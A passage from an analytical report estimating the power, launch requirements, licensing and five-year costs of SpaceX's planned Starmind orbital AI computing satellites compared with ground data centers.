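Pu also appears to be the source of the rumored height of nine rack units. *SpaceX Starmind sateliti* (2026), from the Serbian site Štreberi, reports that he describes Kessel as a horizontal 9U version of the standard rack, about 40 centimeters high to keep the load stable during launch. Having a named source makes the rumor more credible, but Pu's power figures disagree with SpaceX's, so his other details could be wrong too. The article also says SpaceX and Nvidia arranged the rack this way together. It was published three weeks before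 they announced Kyber Galaxy, which is further evidence that Kessel and Kyber Galaxy are the same machine.

### What 10,000 racks would draw

A total of 5 gigawatts requires far more power per rack than Pu gives:

5,000,000 kW ÷ 10,000 racks = 500 kW per rack

The table shows the total for each published power figure, and how many racks 5 gigawatts would take.

| Power per rack | Total for 10,000 racks | Racks needed for 5 GW |
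|---|---|---|
| 175 kW (SpaceX's average) | 1.75 GW | 28,600 |
| 250 kW (SpaceX's peak) | 2.5 GW | 20,000 |
| 280 kW (Pu's average) | 2.8 GW | 17,900 |
| 350–400 kW (Pu's peak) | 3.5–4 GW | 12,500–14,300 |

Pu's two figures for the rack are consistent. According to *SpaceX Starmind sateliti*, he assumes about 4,000 watts per GPU, or 288 kilowatts for all 72. In the standard rack at its highest setting, the GPUs use 165.6 of 220 kilowatts. If the other parts' power use rose in the same proportion, Kessel would draw about 383 kilowatts, which is within Pu's range for the peak. His average is 70 to 80 percent of the peak, slightly above the two-thirds that Musk gives.

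The 4,000-watt figure is the weak point, since a Rubin GPU draws at most 2,300 watts. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026) rates the ground rack at 156 to 227 kilowatts and notes that Nvidia gave no power figure for the space version. Pu's average is therefore well above the ground rack's maximum. He may have been thinking of a package with four pieces of computing silicon, twice as many as Rubin has, which would draw roughly 4,000 watts. Nvidia had planned one for Rubin Ultra but reportedly dropped the idea in July.

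AI1 couldn't run such a rack continuously. Its solar array produces at most about 250 kilowatts, and its reported radiators would have to run at about 90°C to shed 280 kilowatts. SpaceX's average of 175 kilowatts is the better basis for the estimate. At that power, 10,000 racks would total 1.75 gigawatts, about a third of Pu's figure.

### Where the 5 gigawatts might come from

Pu may have counted the power of the whole satellite. A solar array has to produce more than the computer uses on average, and AI1's 250-kilowatt array is 1.43 times its average computing power. The same ratio would give Pu's rack a 400-kilowatt array, or 4 gigawatts for 10,000 racks. Reaching 5 gigawatts would require an array sized for the rack's peak, which makes little sense on a satellite that uses batteries for peaks. Adding 25 percent for cooling to a 400-kilowatt peak, as one might for a data center on the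 ground, also gives 500 kilowatts per rack, but AI1 has no chillers to power.

The 5 gigawatts may instead be a yearly rate, since SpaceX states its targets in gigawatts per year. At 280 kilowatts per rack, 5 gigawatts a year means about 1,500 racks a month. If launches rose steadily from zero in October 2027 to that rate in December 2028, SpaceX would have launched about 11,000 racks by then, close to Pu's 10,000. This reading makes the numbers agree without changing the power of the rack, but EconoTimes presents the 5 gigawatts as total capacity.

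Pu could also have taken the two numbers from different places and combined them without checking one against the other. In June, SpaceX set a goal of 10 gigawatts in about two and a half years, or around the end of 2028. Five gigawatts is half of that goal, while 10,000 racks sounds like an estimate of what suppliers can build.

### FUNDA's order for 6,000 racks

The research newsletter FUNDA came to about a fifth of Pu's total. It reported that SpaceX had ordered 6,000 racks for 2027, and it used SpaceX's average power:

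6,000 racks × 175 kW = 1.05 GW

SpaceX would reach this capacity only if it launched every rack and all of them worked. FUNDA separately forecast about 1 gigawatt operating in orbit by the end of 2028, and called that an optimistic case. Reaching 1 gigawatt would take about 5,700 working racks, which leaves only 300 of the 6,000 to cover launch failures, breakdowns and delays.

Nobody has confirmed the order. EconoTimes reported it as fact on November 8 but called it unverified three days later. Its size matches SpaceX's public goal of deploying 1 gigawatt a year, but anyone could get a similar number by dividing that goal by the power of a rack. Industry observers had already done this by June, when 叶 relayed their estimate of 7,400 racks a year, based on the older GB300 at 135 kilowatts per rack.

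At Morgan Stanley's price for the standard rack, 6,000 racks would cost about $47 billion. SpaceX is now a listed company, so a purchase commitment of that size should eventually appear in its accounts.

FUNDA expects the manufacturer to finish new-product introduction, the trial builds that come before mass production, in May 2027, and to complete production in December. That leaves seven months for 6,000 racks, or about 860 a month. If 43 percent of 84-layer boards were good, as in the earlier illustration, the board maker would have to start about 14,000 boards for those racks and more than 23,000 for Pu's 10,000 racks.

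FUNDA's schedule at least allows time for launches, because SpaceX could build the racks in 2027 and fly most of them in 2028.

### How much each rocket would have to carry

Two launches a week from July 2027 to the end of 2028 come to about 156 flights. With one rack per satellite, each flight would have to carry 64 satellites:

10,000 satellites ÷ 156 flights ≈ 64 per flight

The weight of a satellite is uncertain. At SpaceX's 70 kilowatts per ton, the June design would weigh about 2.1 tons and the revised design about 3.6 tons, or 2.5 tons if SpaceX's figure refers to average power.

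SpaceX has long advertised that Starship can carry about 100 metric tons to low orbit when both stages are reused. The table compares the load that Pu's forecast requires with what 156 flights could deliver at 100 tons each.

| Weight of one satellite | Weight of 64 satellites | Satellites per 100-ton flight | Satellites after 156 flights | Average computing power in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
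| 2.1 tons (June design) | 137 tons | 46 | 7,200 | 0.86 GW |
| 2.5 tons (revised design) | 160 tons | 40 | 6,200 | 1.09 GW |
| 3.6 tons (revised design) | 229 tons | 28 | 4,400 | 0.76 GW |

Even if SpaceX kept to Pu's launch schedule and used every flight for Starmind, it would end 2028 with roughly 0.8 to 1.1 gigawatts. That is close to FUNDA's optimistic case and about a fifth of Pu's forecast. Launching 10,000 satellites would take between 218 and 358 flights. Reaching 5 gigawatts at 175 kilowatts per satellite would take more than 700 flights.

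Some of these assumptions favor Pu's forecast. Musk doesn't expect the first AI1 satellite to fly until the fourth quarter of 2027. Without the flights from July to September, about 130 remain, and each would have to carry 77 satellites.

The orbit also reduces the payload. The Earth's rotation adds about 0.4 kilometers per second to rockets launched eastward from Texas or Florida. AI1's sun-synchronous orbit runs almost north to south, so Starship has to make up that speed with its own fuel. By a rough calculation, this would reduce a 100-ton payload by about a quarter if the upper stage weighs 150 tons empty.

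Space inside the rocket could also be a limit. If each folded satellite is only as thick as a 0.40-meter rack, a stack of 64 would be about 26 meters tall. That is about half the length of Starship's upper stage, and fuel tanks take up most of that stage. Two stacks side by side would be about 13 meters tall, which is more realistic, but the folded solar panels and radiators also need room.

Musk has spoken of a later, larger version of Starship that could carry about 200 tons, enough for 64 of the lighter satellites but not 64 of the heaviest. SpaceX would have to introduce it while increasing its launch rate from a few flights a year to two a week.

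### Starship's flight record

Starship first flew in April 2023. On September 10, 2026, SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told a Goldman Sachs conference that Starship's 14th flight would take place later that month, according to *SpaceX再签AI算力大单、CFO称年底ARR有望冲千亿美元，明年首发太空算力卫星* (李, 2026). Starship had therefore flown 13 times in 41 months, about once every three months. Pu's schedule requires flights about 27 times as often, beginning less than a year after Johnsen spoke.

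Johnsen expected Flight 14 to be the first to earn revenue, with production V3 Starlink satellites on board. He also said SpaceX aimed to recover both stages later in 2026 and to reuse them more in 2027. Pu's schedule depends on recovering the upper stage, because otherwise SpaceX would have to build two new ones every week.

SpaceX has reached such a launch rate before with its smaller Falcon 9 rocket, which first flew in 2010 and didn't average two flights a week over a full year until 2024. Starship would have to get there in a little over four years. SpaceX learned a lot about recovering and reusing boosters from Falcon 9, so Starship may well improve faster. But SpaceX has never reused a Falcon 9 upper stage, which would have to survive reentry from orbital speed.

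The number of pads looks like less of a problem, since two launches a week from four pads means one launch per pad every two weeks. But Pu expects two launches a week from the middle of 2027 and the fourth pad only by the end of that year, so each pad may have to launch more often until then.

SpaceX also needs launch permits. In May 2025, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration allowed up to 25 Starship launches a year from Starbase in Texas. At that limit, SpaceX would have to make about 79 of 104 yearly launches from Florida. The $100 billion spaceport it plans in Louisiana would open too late for the 2028 forecast. Buntz reports that construction should begin in 2027 and that the first launch could come in 2029 at the earliest.

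### Competition from Starlink

Starmind will have to share Starship with SpaceX's communications satellites. In January 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) authorized another 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites, for a total of 15,000. In October it approved 15,000 more that connect directly to phones and other devices, SatNews (2026) reported. Johnsen said that launches of the next direct-to-phone satellites would continue through 2027 and that their service should begin in the first half of 2028. Pu expects Starmind to grow over the same period.

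SpaceX plans to launch about 60 V3 Starlinks at a time. Launching 7,500 at that rate would take 125 flights, four fifths of the 156 in Pu's schedule. SpaceX doesn't need to launch them all by 2028, but it has good reason to put Starlink first, because Starlink is its most profitable division, according to Buntz, while a Starmind satellite would be the first of its kind and might not work.

If Starlink took half of the 156 flights, the other 78 could carry 2,200 to 3,100 of the revised Starmind satellites, or about 0.4 to 0.5 gigawatts. One Starship flight a week from October 2027, with half for Starmind, would be a slower but still very ambitious schedule. It would put 900 to 1,300 satellites in orbit by the end of 2028, with 0.16 to 0.22 gigawatts of average computing power. That would be a far larger computing network than anyone has put in space so far.

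### SpaceX's own targets

Pu's forecast is lower than SpaceX's own plans from June. In the video that introduced AI1, Musk aimed for about 1 gigawatt a year by the end of 2027 and roughly tenfold growth each year after that, according to 智东西's *史上最大IPO前夜，马斯克把自己的太空算力蓝图公开了* (2026). SpaceX would reach 10 gigawatts in about two and a half years and 100 gigawatts in about three and a half. The long-term goal is 1,000 gigawatts, which the article equates to twice the current generating capacity of the United States. Uko's *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (2026) reports on the plant that would build the satellites and quotes a statement that the 100-gigawatt goal "may be possible by 2030".

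The 100-gigawatt end of this plan is consistent with the launch rates Musk has described. At 70 kilowatts per ton, 100 gigawatts of satellites would weigh about 1.4 million tons and need about 14,000 flights carrying 100 tons each. In February, Musk said SpaceX was preparing for 10,000 to 30,000 launches a year. He also predicted that within five years it would launch more AI computing every year than the total then on Earth.

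The first step is harder to reconcile with the schedule. If each satellite provides 175 kilowatts, launching 1 gigawatt a year means launching about 110 satellites a week, which would take three or four Starship flights. SpaceX would have to reach that pace in the same quarter it hopes to launch its first satellite. The target makes more sense as the rate at which the factory could build satellites, and Uko's article ties it to the factory. In that case, finished satellites would wait on the ground for rockets.

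Later company statements were less specific. Musk's August schedule gave no figure in gigawatts for orbit, and neither did Johnsen's September remarks, which also put the expansion around 2028.

SpaceX was more cautious still in its prospectus, filed in May for its share sale. It expected to begin deployment "as early as 2028", slightly later than Musk's date for the first launch. EconoTimes reports that SpaceX also warned that orbital AI computing was unproven at commercial scale, and that the timeline and number of launches required could be difficult or impossible to determine. Pu's forecast depends on a weekly launch rate, which SpaceX, with far better knowledge of its own rockets, told investors it might be unable to give.

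Musk's record with Starship is another reason for doubt. In September 2019 he said it could reach orbit within six months, but the complete rocket made its first test flight three and a half years later. SpaceX has been much faster with data centers. Johnsen expected more than 2 gigawatts on the ground by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 10 in 2027. On October 20, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026), Musk said the company could add about 10 gigawatts in 2027. Shortly afterward, Knuhtsen and colleagues reported the increase to 13. These projects show that SpaceX can buy and install tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs quickly, but they provide little evidence about Starship, which is the main constraint on Pu's forecast.

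Orbit would still be a small part of SpaceX's computing in 2028. If all 10,000 of Pu's racks flew, their 1.75 gigawatts would equal 13 percent of the 13 gigawatts planned on the ground for 2027 alone.

### The license for a million satellites

SpaceX applied to the FCC on January 30, 2026, for permission to operate up to a million computing satellites. The FCC accepted the application for review on February 4, which opened it to public comment but gave SpaceX no right to launch. About 1,500 comments followed. The American Astronomical Society asked the agency to reject the plan because of collision risks and interference with telescopes. Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, called the application speculative.

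According to Buntz, Amazon calculated that a million satellites would need about 200,000 replacements a year, or 550 a day, if each lasted five years. Every replacement would have to pass tests for radiation, vacuum, heat and vibration before launch. Pu's forecast is much smaller, but to meet it SpaceX would still have to finish about 18 satellites a day from July 2027 to the end of 2028.

The FCC approved part of the application on November 25 and deferred the rest. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) lists the deadlines for having satellites in operation:

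| Deadline (November 25) | Satellites required |
|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 |
| 2035 | 100,000 |
| 2038 | 500,000 |
| 2040 | All those authorized |

The license isn't evidence that SpaceX will launch soon. The company could wait almost seven years to launch its first satellite and still meet the first deadline. If Pu is right, SpaceX will have 10,000 satellites in orbit about five years before the license requires any. It would then have nearly seven years to launch the other 90,000 by the 2035 deadline.

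The conditions also limit the satellites' altitude. SpaceX asked for 500 to 2,000 kilometers, but *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the approved range as 500 to 1,002 kilometers. Lasers will carry most of the traffic between satellites. The FCC also allowed radio links for backup and emergency control, but SpaceX may not cause interference on those frequencies or claim protection from it.

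SpaceX still has to give the FCC a debris plan for satellites above 600 kilometers, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). It will need the plan before it can use four of the six altitude bands it proposed. Atmospheric drag is weaker at those heights, so a dead satellite can stay in orbit for decades. AI1's planned altitude of about 600 kilometers is right at the limit, so SpaceX can probably start without the plan. Boucher (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*, writes that the first Starmind satellites would fly just below some Canadian ones.

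## What computing in orbit would cost compared with the ground

Processors make up most of the cost of computing on the ground, and they cost about the same in orbit. Electricity is a small part of the ground cost, so free sunlight saves little, while the satellite and its launch add a lot. In the worked example below, a Kessel rack costs about 85 percent more over five years in orbit than on the ground at today's launch prices, and about 35 percent more at the launch price SpaceX hopes to reach.

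### Why free sunlight saves so little

SemiAnalysis published a cost model for space data centers in June 2026. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026) uses it to compare the cost of running a cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs, from the Blackwell generation, on the ground and in orbit. On the ground, each GPU costs $2.37 an hour. The computers account for $1.81 of that and the building for $0.36. Electricity and other running costs account for the remaining $0.21, so free electricity would save at most 9 percent.

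The same GPU costs $8.64 an hour in orbit. The computers account for $2.00 of that, slightly more than on the ground because investors want a higher return for the risk. The satellite and its launch account for $6.29, partly because SemiAnalysis expects a satellite to last five years and a building to last 15.

If launch becomes cheap, chips would be the main cost in orbit, as they are on the ground. Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, describes work by Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Turyshev calculated that replacing only a satellite's computers when they become obsolete, and keeping its solar panels, would cut the cargo by 43 percent but the cost of each calculation by only 10 percent, because new processors and memory are so expensive.

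Estimates of the chips' share of data center costs on the ground vary. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* puts computing hardware at 35 to 40 percent of the cost of building a data center, but the title of the Epoch AI analysis it cites for this puts servers at 60 percent of the total cost of ownership. If the chips' share is lower, moving to orbit could save more.

### One rack for five years

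The example uses the same rack in orbit and on the ground. It costs $7.8 million, Morgan Stanley's estimate for the standard rack, and draws 175 kilowatts, AI1's average.

On the ground, SemiAnalysis's figures work out to about $12,500 per kilowatt for the building, including its cooling and power equipment. The example assumes that this covers the land as well. Five years use up a third of the building's life, or $0.73 million. Electricity costs 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and cooling and other losses add 35 percent to what the rack draws:

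175 kW × 1.35 × 43,830 h × $0.087 ≈ $0.90 million

Staff and other running costs add about $0.10 million.

The satellite would weigh 3.6 tons, including the 500-kilogram rack, if SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton refers to peak power. The cost of building it is the least certain number. 钛媒体's *贵3倍也要上天，国际巨头押注太空算力到底在赌什么？* (2026) cites the aerospace engineer Andrew McCalip, who puts satellites at nearly $1,000 per kilogram, but this is weak evidence because the publisher labels the article as AI-generated. At that price, the satellite without the rack would cost about $3.1 million. Scaling up SemiAnalysis's 2026 figures by power gives $8.6 million, but those figures are for a small satellite that nobody mass-produces.

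Forethought puts today's launch price at roughly $1,500 per kilogram, within SemiAnalysis's range of $1,400 to $1,800 for Falcon 9. SpaceX envisions $250 per kilogram for Starship, according to SemiAnalysis. Ground control costs $4,167 a month per satellite in SemiAnalysis's model. The example uses a permanent GPU failure rate of 2.6 percent a year, the lowest of those considered earlier. At that rate, an average of 6.2 percent of the GPUs would be out of action over the five years, which raises the cost per working GPU.

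| Millions of dollars over five years | Ground | Orbit, launch at $1,500/kg | Orbit, launch at $250/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | 7.80 | 7.80 | 7.80 |
| Building, cooling equipment and land | 0.73 | – | – |
| Electricity | 0.90 | – | – |
| Staff and other running costs | 0.10 | – | – |
| Satellite without the rack | – | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Launch | – | 5.40 | 0.90 |
| Ground control and links | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
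| Capacity lost to failures | – | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| **Total** | **9.53** | **17.65** | **12.85** |

The rack makes up 82 percent of the cost on the ground, 44 percent in orbit at today's launch price, and 61 percent in orbit at the lower launch price.

Most of these assumptions favor orbit. The example includes far fewer spare GPUs than the 20 percent SemiAnalysis allows for, and it leaves out interest. SemiAnalysis assumes that investors in space data centers want 15 percent a year at first, compared with 10.3 percent on the ground. For a $7.8 million rack, that difference is about $1.1 million over five years, more than the electricity bill. 钛媒体 relays a report that some of SpaceX's lenders want to forbid it from launching chips used as collateral, because nobody could repossess them.

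The cost of computing in orbit depends heavily on the satellite's weight. The satellite would weigh 2.5 tons if SpaceX's figure refers to average power. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, estimates 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, or 6 to 10 tons for 175 kilowatts. The next table shows how much more the rack would cost in orbit than on the ground at three weights, with the other assumptions unchanged.

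| Weight of the satellite | Launch at $1,500/kg | Launch at $250/kg | Launch at $100/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 tons | 54% | 19% | 15% |
| 3.6 tons | 85% | 35% | 29% |
| 6 tons (Turyshev's low estimate) | 152% | 68% | 58% |

### The launch price at which the costs are equal

After paying for the rack and ground control and allowing for failures, SpaceX could spend only about $0.89 million on the satellite and its launch before orbit became more expensive than the ground. For the 3.6-ton satellite:

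break-even launch price = ($0.89 million − cost of satellite) ÷ 3,600 kg

If the satellite cost nothing to build, the break-even launch price would be $246 per kilogram, almost exactly what SpaceX hopes for. If the satellite cost $0.5 million, the break-even price would fall to about $107. At the example's $3.1 million, orbit would cost more than the ground even if launches were free.

Cheap launches alone are therefore not enough to make computing in orbit match the ground on cost. Cutting the launch price from $1,500 to $250 per kilogram saves $4.8 million per rack, but going from $250 to $50 saves only another $0.8 million. After that, the main obstacle is the cost of the satellite. To break even at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, SpaceX would have to build everything around the rack, including the solar array, radiators, batteries and lasers, for about $170 per kilogram. SpaceX has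 the best chance of anyone to lower that cost because it already mass-produces satellites, but it hasn't published what AI1 costs.

Turyshev's first paper reached a similar result by a different method, comparing the combined cost of construction and launch with the cost of ground infrastructure, which it put at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, construction and launch together would have to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to match that. Falcon 9's list price for launch alone is about $3,400 per kilogram. The paper's $40,000 figure is far above SemiAnalysis's $12,500 per kilowatt, so the lower end of its range is more realistic for a company that can still find ordinary sites.

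Forethought estimates that a Starship launch would cost SpaceX about $228 per kilogram if it recovers only the booster and uses each one ten times. Reusing both stages ten times would lower that to $93, and 25 times to $51. Outside customers would presumably pay more. SpaceX would launch Starmind at cost, an advantage that competitors such as Starcloud lack. Starship's flight record so far doesn't show when it will reach these levels of reuse.

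### Published estimates

Estimates of when computing in orbit will cost as little as computing on the ground range from 2027 to never. The estimate in Bain & Company's *Orbital Data Centers Beyond the Grid* falls in the middle.

| Estimate | Cost in orbit compared with the ground | When the costs meet |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, according to 李 | – | Around 2027 |
| Forethought | 28% more at $250/kg; 7% less at $100/kg | Three to five years from May 2026, if Starship stays on track |
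| Bain & Company | About 50% more today | Mid-2030s, at $50–100/kg |
| SemiAnalysis, main scenario | Over four times as much in 2026; about 30% more in the early 2030s | Late 2030s to about 2040 |
| Turyshev's later paper, according to Tomaswick | 19–29% more at $100/kg | When electricity on the ground costs about 25 cents per kWh |
| Boston Consulting Group, according to 钛媒体 | More in every scenario | Not by 2040 |

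Both extremes in the table come from weak sources. Johnsen spoke at an investor conference and, as far as 李 reports, gave no calculation. He argued that reusing Starship would lower costs in orbit while power, cooling and land became more expensive on the ground. But SpaceX doesn't plan to launch its first computing satellite until late 2027, so a crossover that year is at most a forecast based on falling costs. In the worked example, a crossover would also require a satellite that costs almost nothing. The Boston Consulting Group figures come from the AI-generated article, so they need checking against the original.

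Forethought's estimate and the worked example differ mainly in the cost of the satellite. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, Forethought estimates that everything except the computers, including launch and replacements, would cost $1.65 million for 175 kilowatts, compared with $4.5 million in the example. Forethought assumes cheaper, lighter equipment that nobody has yet built at this scale. At $250 per kilogram, the two results are closer, with orbit costing 28 percent more than the ground in Forethought's model and 35 percent more in the example.

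The fourfold cost gap in SemiAnalysis's study is larger than the example's because the study assumes a small, expensive satellite that is about twice as heavy per kilowatt as SpaceX's figure implies. SemiAnalysis also notes that 30-kilowatt satellites are too small to be economical. Its forecast depends on large cost reductions for launch, radiators and solar arrays, and on solving the radiation and repair problems by about 2040. In a second scenario, named after Elon Musk, construction on the ground peaks in 2028 and stays low for decades. Costs in orbit and on the ground would be nearly equal by the early 2030s, mainly because computing on the ground would become more expensive.

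Bain's estimate of today's gap is probably too low, because it prices Falcon 9 launches at about $600 per kilogram, less than half the figure SemiAnalysis and Forethought give. The worked example also gives a gap of 49 percent at that price. Bain also says that launching a 100-megawatt system today would cost more than its computing hardware, which doesn't fit its other numbers. It expects 1 gigawatt to need about 1,000 Falcon 9 flights of 23 tons each. At $600 per kilogram, those flights would cost about $14,000 per kilowatt, while the Rubin rack costs about $45,000 per kilowatt.

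The example gives 15 to 29 percent at $100 per kilogram for the two weights that SpaceX's figure implies, which agrees well with Turyshev's later result. Tomaswick notes that the break-even electricity price of 25 cents is more than three times what industrial data centers pay in Texas and higher than even the 21 cents that industrial users pay in California.

The highest published figure is from Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* (2026) reports her saying that space data centers could cost up to 100 times as much as those on the ground. That can't be the total cost ratio for a mass-produced satellite like AI1, because the same computers are most of the cost on the ground. 钛媒体 reports that she was comparing launch costs with the cost of building on the ground. Even by that comparison, the example gives a ratio of only about two and a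 half at today's prices.

### What a satellite with 72 GPUs could sell

Bill Ray, an analyst at Gartner, has called the plans for orbital data centers "peak insanity". According to heise online's *Peak insanity*, he thinks sending data up from Earth, processing it and sending it back won't work because the links are too slow. He also cites the cost of launch, the difficulty of cooling in a vacuum and the lack of engineers to make repairs in orbit. His objection about data applies only to some kinds of work.

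Starlink's current laser links carry up to 100 gigabits per second. Google's design for satellites flying close together would reach 1 to 2 terabits per second, according to Forethought. The table compares a 1-terabit link with connections on the ground.

| Connection | Capacity in each direction |
|---|---|
| NVLink, all 72 GPUs together | 1,037 Tb/s |
| Network cards that connect one ground rack to others | 115 Tb/s |
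| NVLink, one GPU | 14.4 Tb/s |
| Laser link between satellites | 1 Tb/s |

The laser link has about a thousandth of the capacity inside the rack, and a fourteenth of a single GPU's capacity. This limit affects only work spread over many satellites.

Answering questions with a finished model can stay on one satellite. A trillion-parameter model fits easily in the rack's memory, and only the question and the answer have to travel. SemiAnalysis's benchmarks show a B300 producing about 5,100 tokens a second with the language model DeepSeek R1. If each token is about four bytes of text, 72 such GPUs would send:

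72 × 5,100 tokens/s × 4 bytes × 8 bits ≈ 12 megabits per second

Even if Rubin were ten times as fast and the questions were much longer than the answers, a 1-terabit link would have capacity to spare, so Ray's objection doesn't apply to text. It is stronger for video, and for companies that would have to upload large datasets before the satellite could start computing.

Nishball and colleagues estimate that passing data between satellites can add 30 to 80 milliseconds each way. Someone already waiting several seconds for a chatbot or an AI agent would hardly notice the delay. Jobs without a waiting user, such as summarizing documents overnight or generating text to train other models, suit a satellite even better because it could slow down in the Earth's shadow or restart after a radiation error without disrupting anyone.

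Training a large model is different because all the racks have to agree on every change to it. Each rack processes its own share of the training text and works out how to adjust the parameters. The racks then average these adjustments, called gradients, before the next step. Suppose 100 racks train a model with a trillion parameters, with two bytes per gradient. In the usual method, each rack sends roughly twice the full set of gradients:

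2 × 1 trillion × 2 bytes = 4 terabytes = 32 terabits

A laser link would take 32 seconds to send this data, while a ground rack's network cards would take 0.28 seconds. If each step covers 10 million tokens and the GPUs reach 40 percent of their eight-bit peak speed, the calculation would take about 1.2 seconds. The satellites would then spend over 96 percent of their time waiting for data.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* also finds that training on 8,000 satellites with 100-gigabit links would be 100 to 1,000 times slower than in a data center on the ground, though it calls its model crude. Links of 10 terabits would help a lot, but signals would still have to pass through many satellites. Using fewer, more powerful satellites wouldn't solve the problem either, because there would also be fewer links. The paper considers even ten years optimistic for competitive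 training in orbit, unless someone finds a method that exchanges much less data.

A single satellite could still train small models or adapt a larger one to a customer's needs. It could also analyze images from other satellites, which is the only job Ray expects orbital computers to do for the foreseeable future. But Starmind's main customers would be people on Earth, who can buy the same answers from a ground data center. Few will care where the GPUs are unless the price differs.

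### Whether scarcity could justify the price

Supporters of orbital computing reply that cost comparisons assume a company can build on the ground at all. Nishball and colleagues report that a grid connection in northern Virginia takes about seven years, and that gas turbines are also in short supply. Local opposition is growing, and had blocked or delayed $98 billion of U.S. projects by mid-2025, according to an industry tracker's estimate cited by Forethought. In October 2026, a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year moratorium on new data centers, according to DCD's *Orbital data centers?*. SpaceX itself had not identified sites for nearly 4 of the 13 gigawatts it wants in 2027.

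Some customers already pay enough to make an expensive rack worthwhile. According to 李, Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month for ground computing in a deal involving about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about $11.45 per GPU-hour. Anthropic's contract works out to about $7.80. SemiAnalysis's estimate of the cost in orbit, $8.64, lies between the two. But almost all of SpaceX's contracts allow either side to leave after a few months, while a satellite has to earn money for five years. Prices can also fall quickly. 钛媒体 reports that one index of GPU rents dropped about 14 percent in 30 days in November.

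High rents also don't make orbit the better choice, because the same rack would earn more profit on the ground. Orbit makes sense only if the rack would otherwise sit idle. At Anthropic's rate, 72 GPUs bring in about $409,000 a month:

$3.32 million extra cost ÷ $409,000 ≈ 8 months

At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, SpaceX would be better off financially with orbit if the satellite started work more than eight months before a ground site was ready. At today's launch price, the satellite would need a head start of about 20 months. These estimates count every month of waiting as lost revenue, which favors orbit, since an idle rack could still earn money later.

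Waits are longer than that in many places, but a company can build somewhere else or generate its own power. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a data center with its own generators costs up to $20 million per megawatt and that its electricity costs up to 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even at those upper limits, the two add about $1.3 million to the rack's five-year cost on the ground, while orbit adds $3.3 million at the launch price SpaceX hopes to reach. Ray mentions other alternatives, including data centers under water, in Iceland and in the Saudi desert. He also worries that enthusiasm for orbit will draw money away from the power supply that computing on the ground needs.

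Computing in orbit also faces limits, because the dawn-dusk orbit that gives AI1 nearly constant sunlight is a narrow band with room for a limited number of satellites, and SpaceX needs permits for its launches. SpaceX might accept losses anyway. Forethought suggests that a few years without a serious competitor to Starship could let SpaceX dominate the market before others arrive.

The chip shortage is a bigger problem for the scarcity argument. Nishball and colleagues expect data center capacity outside China to grow from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to as much as 338 in 2030, and think chip production will limit AI before power does. Satellites need the same chips, so as long as ground sites are waiting for GPUs, SpaceX could install every rack it launches more cheaply on Earth. A premium of around a third could make sense in the 2030s if chip production catches up and governments or power shortages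 stop new construction in most places, but local bans and long grid queues alone don't justify it.
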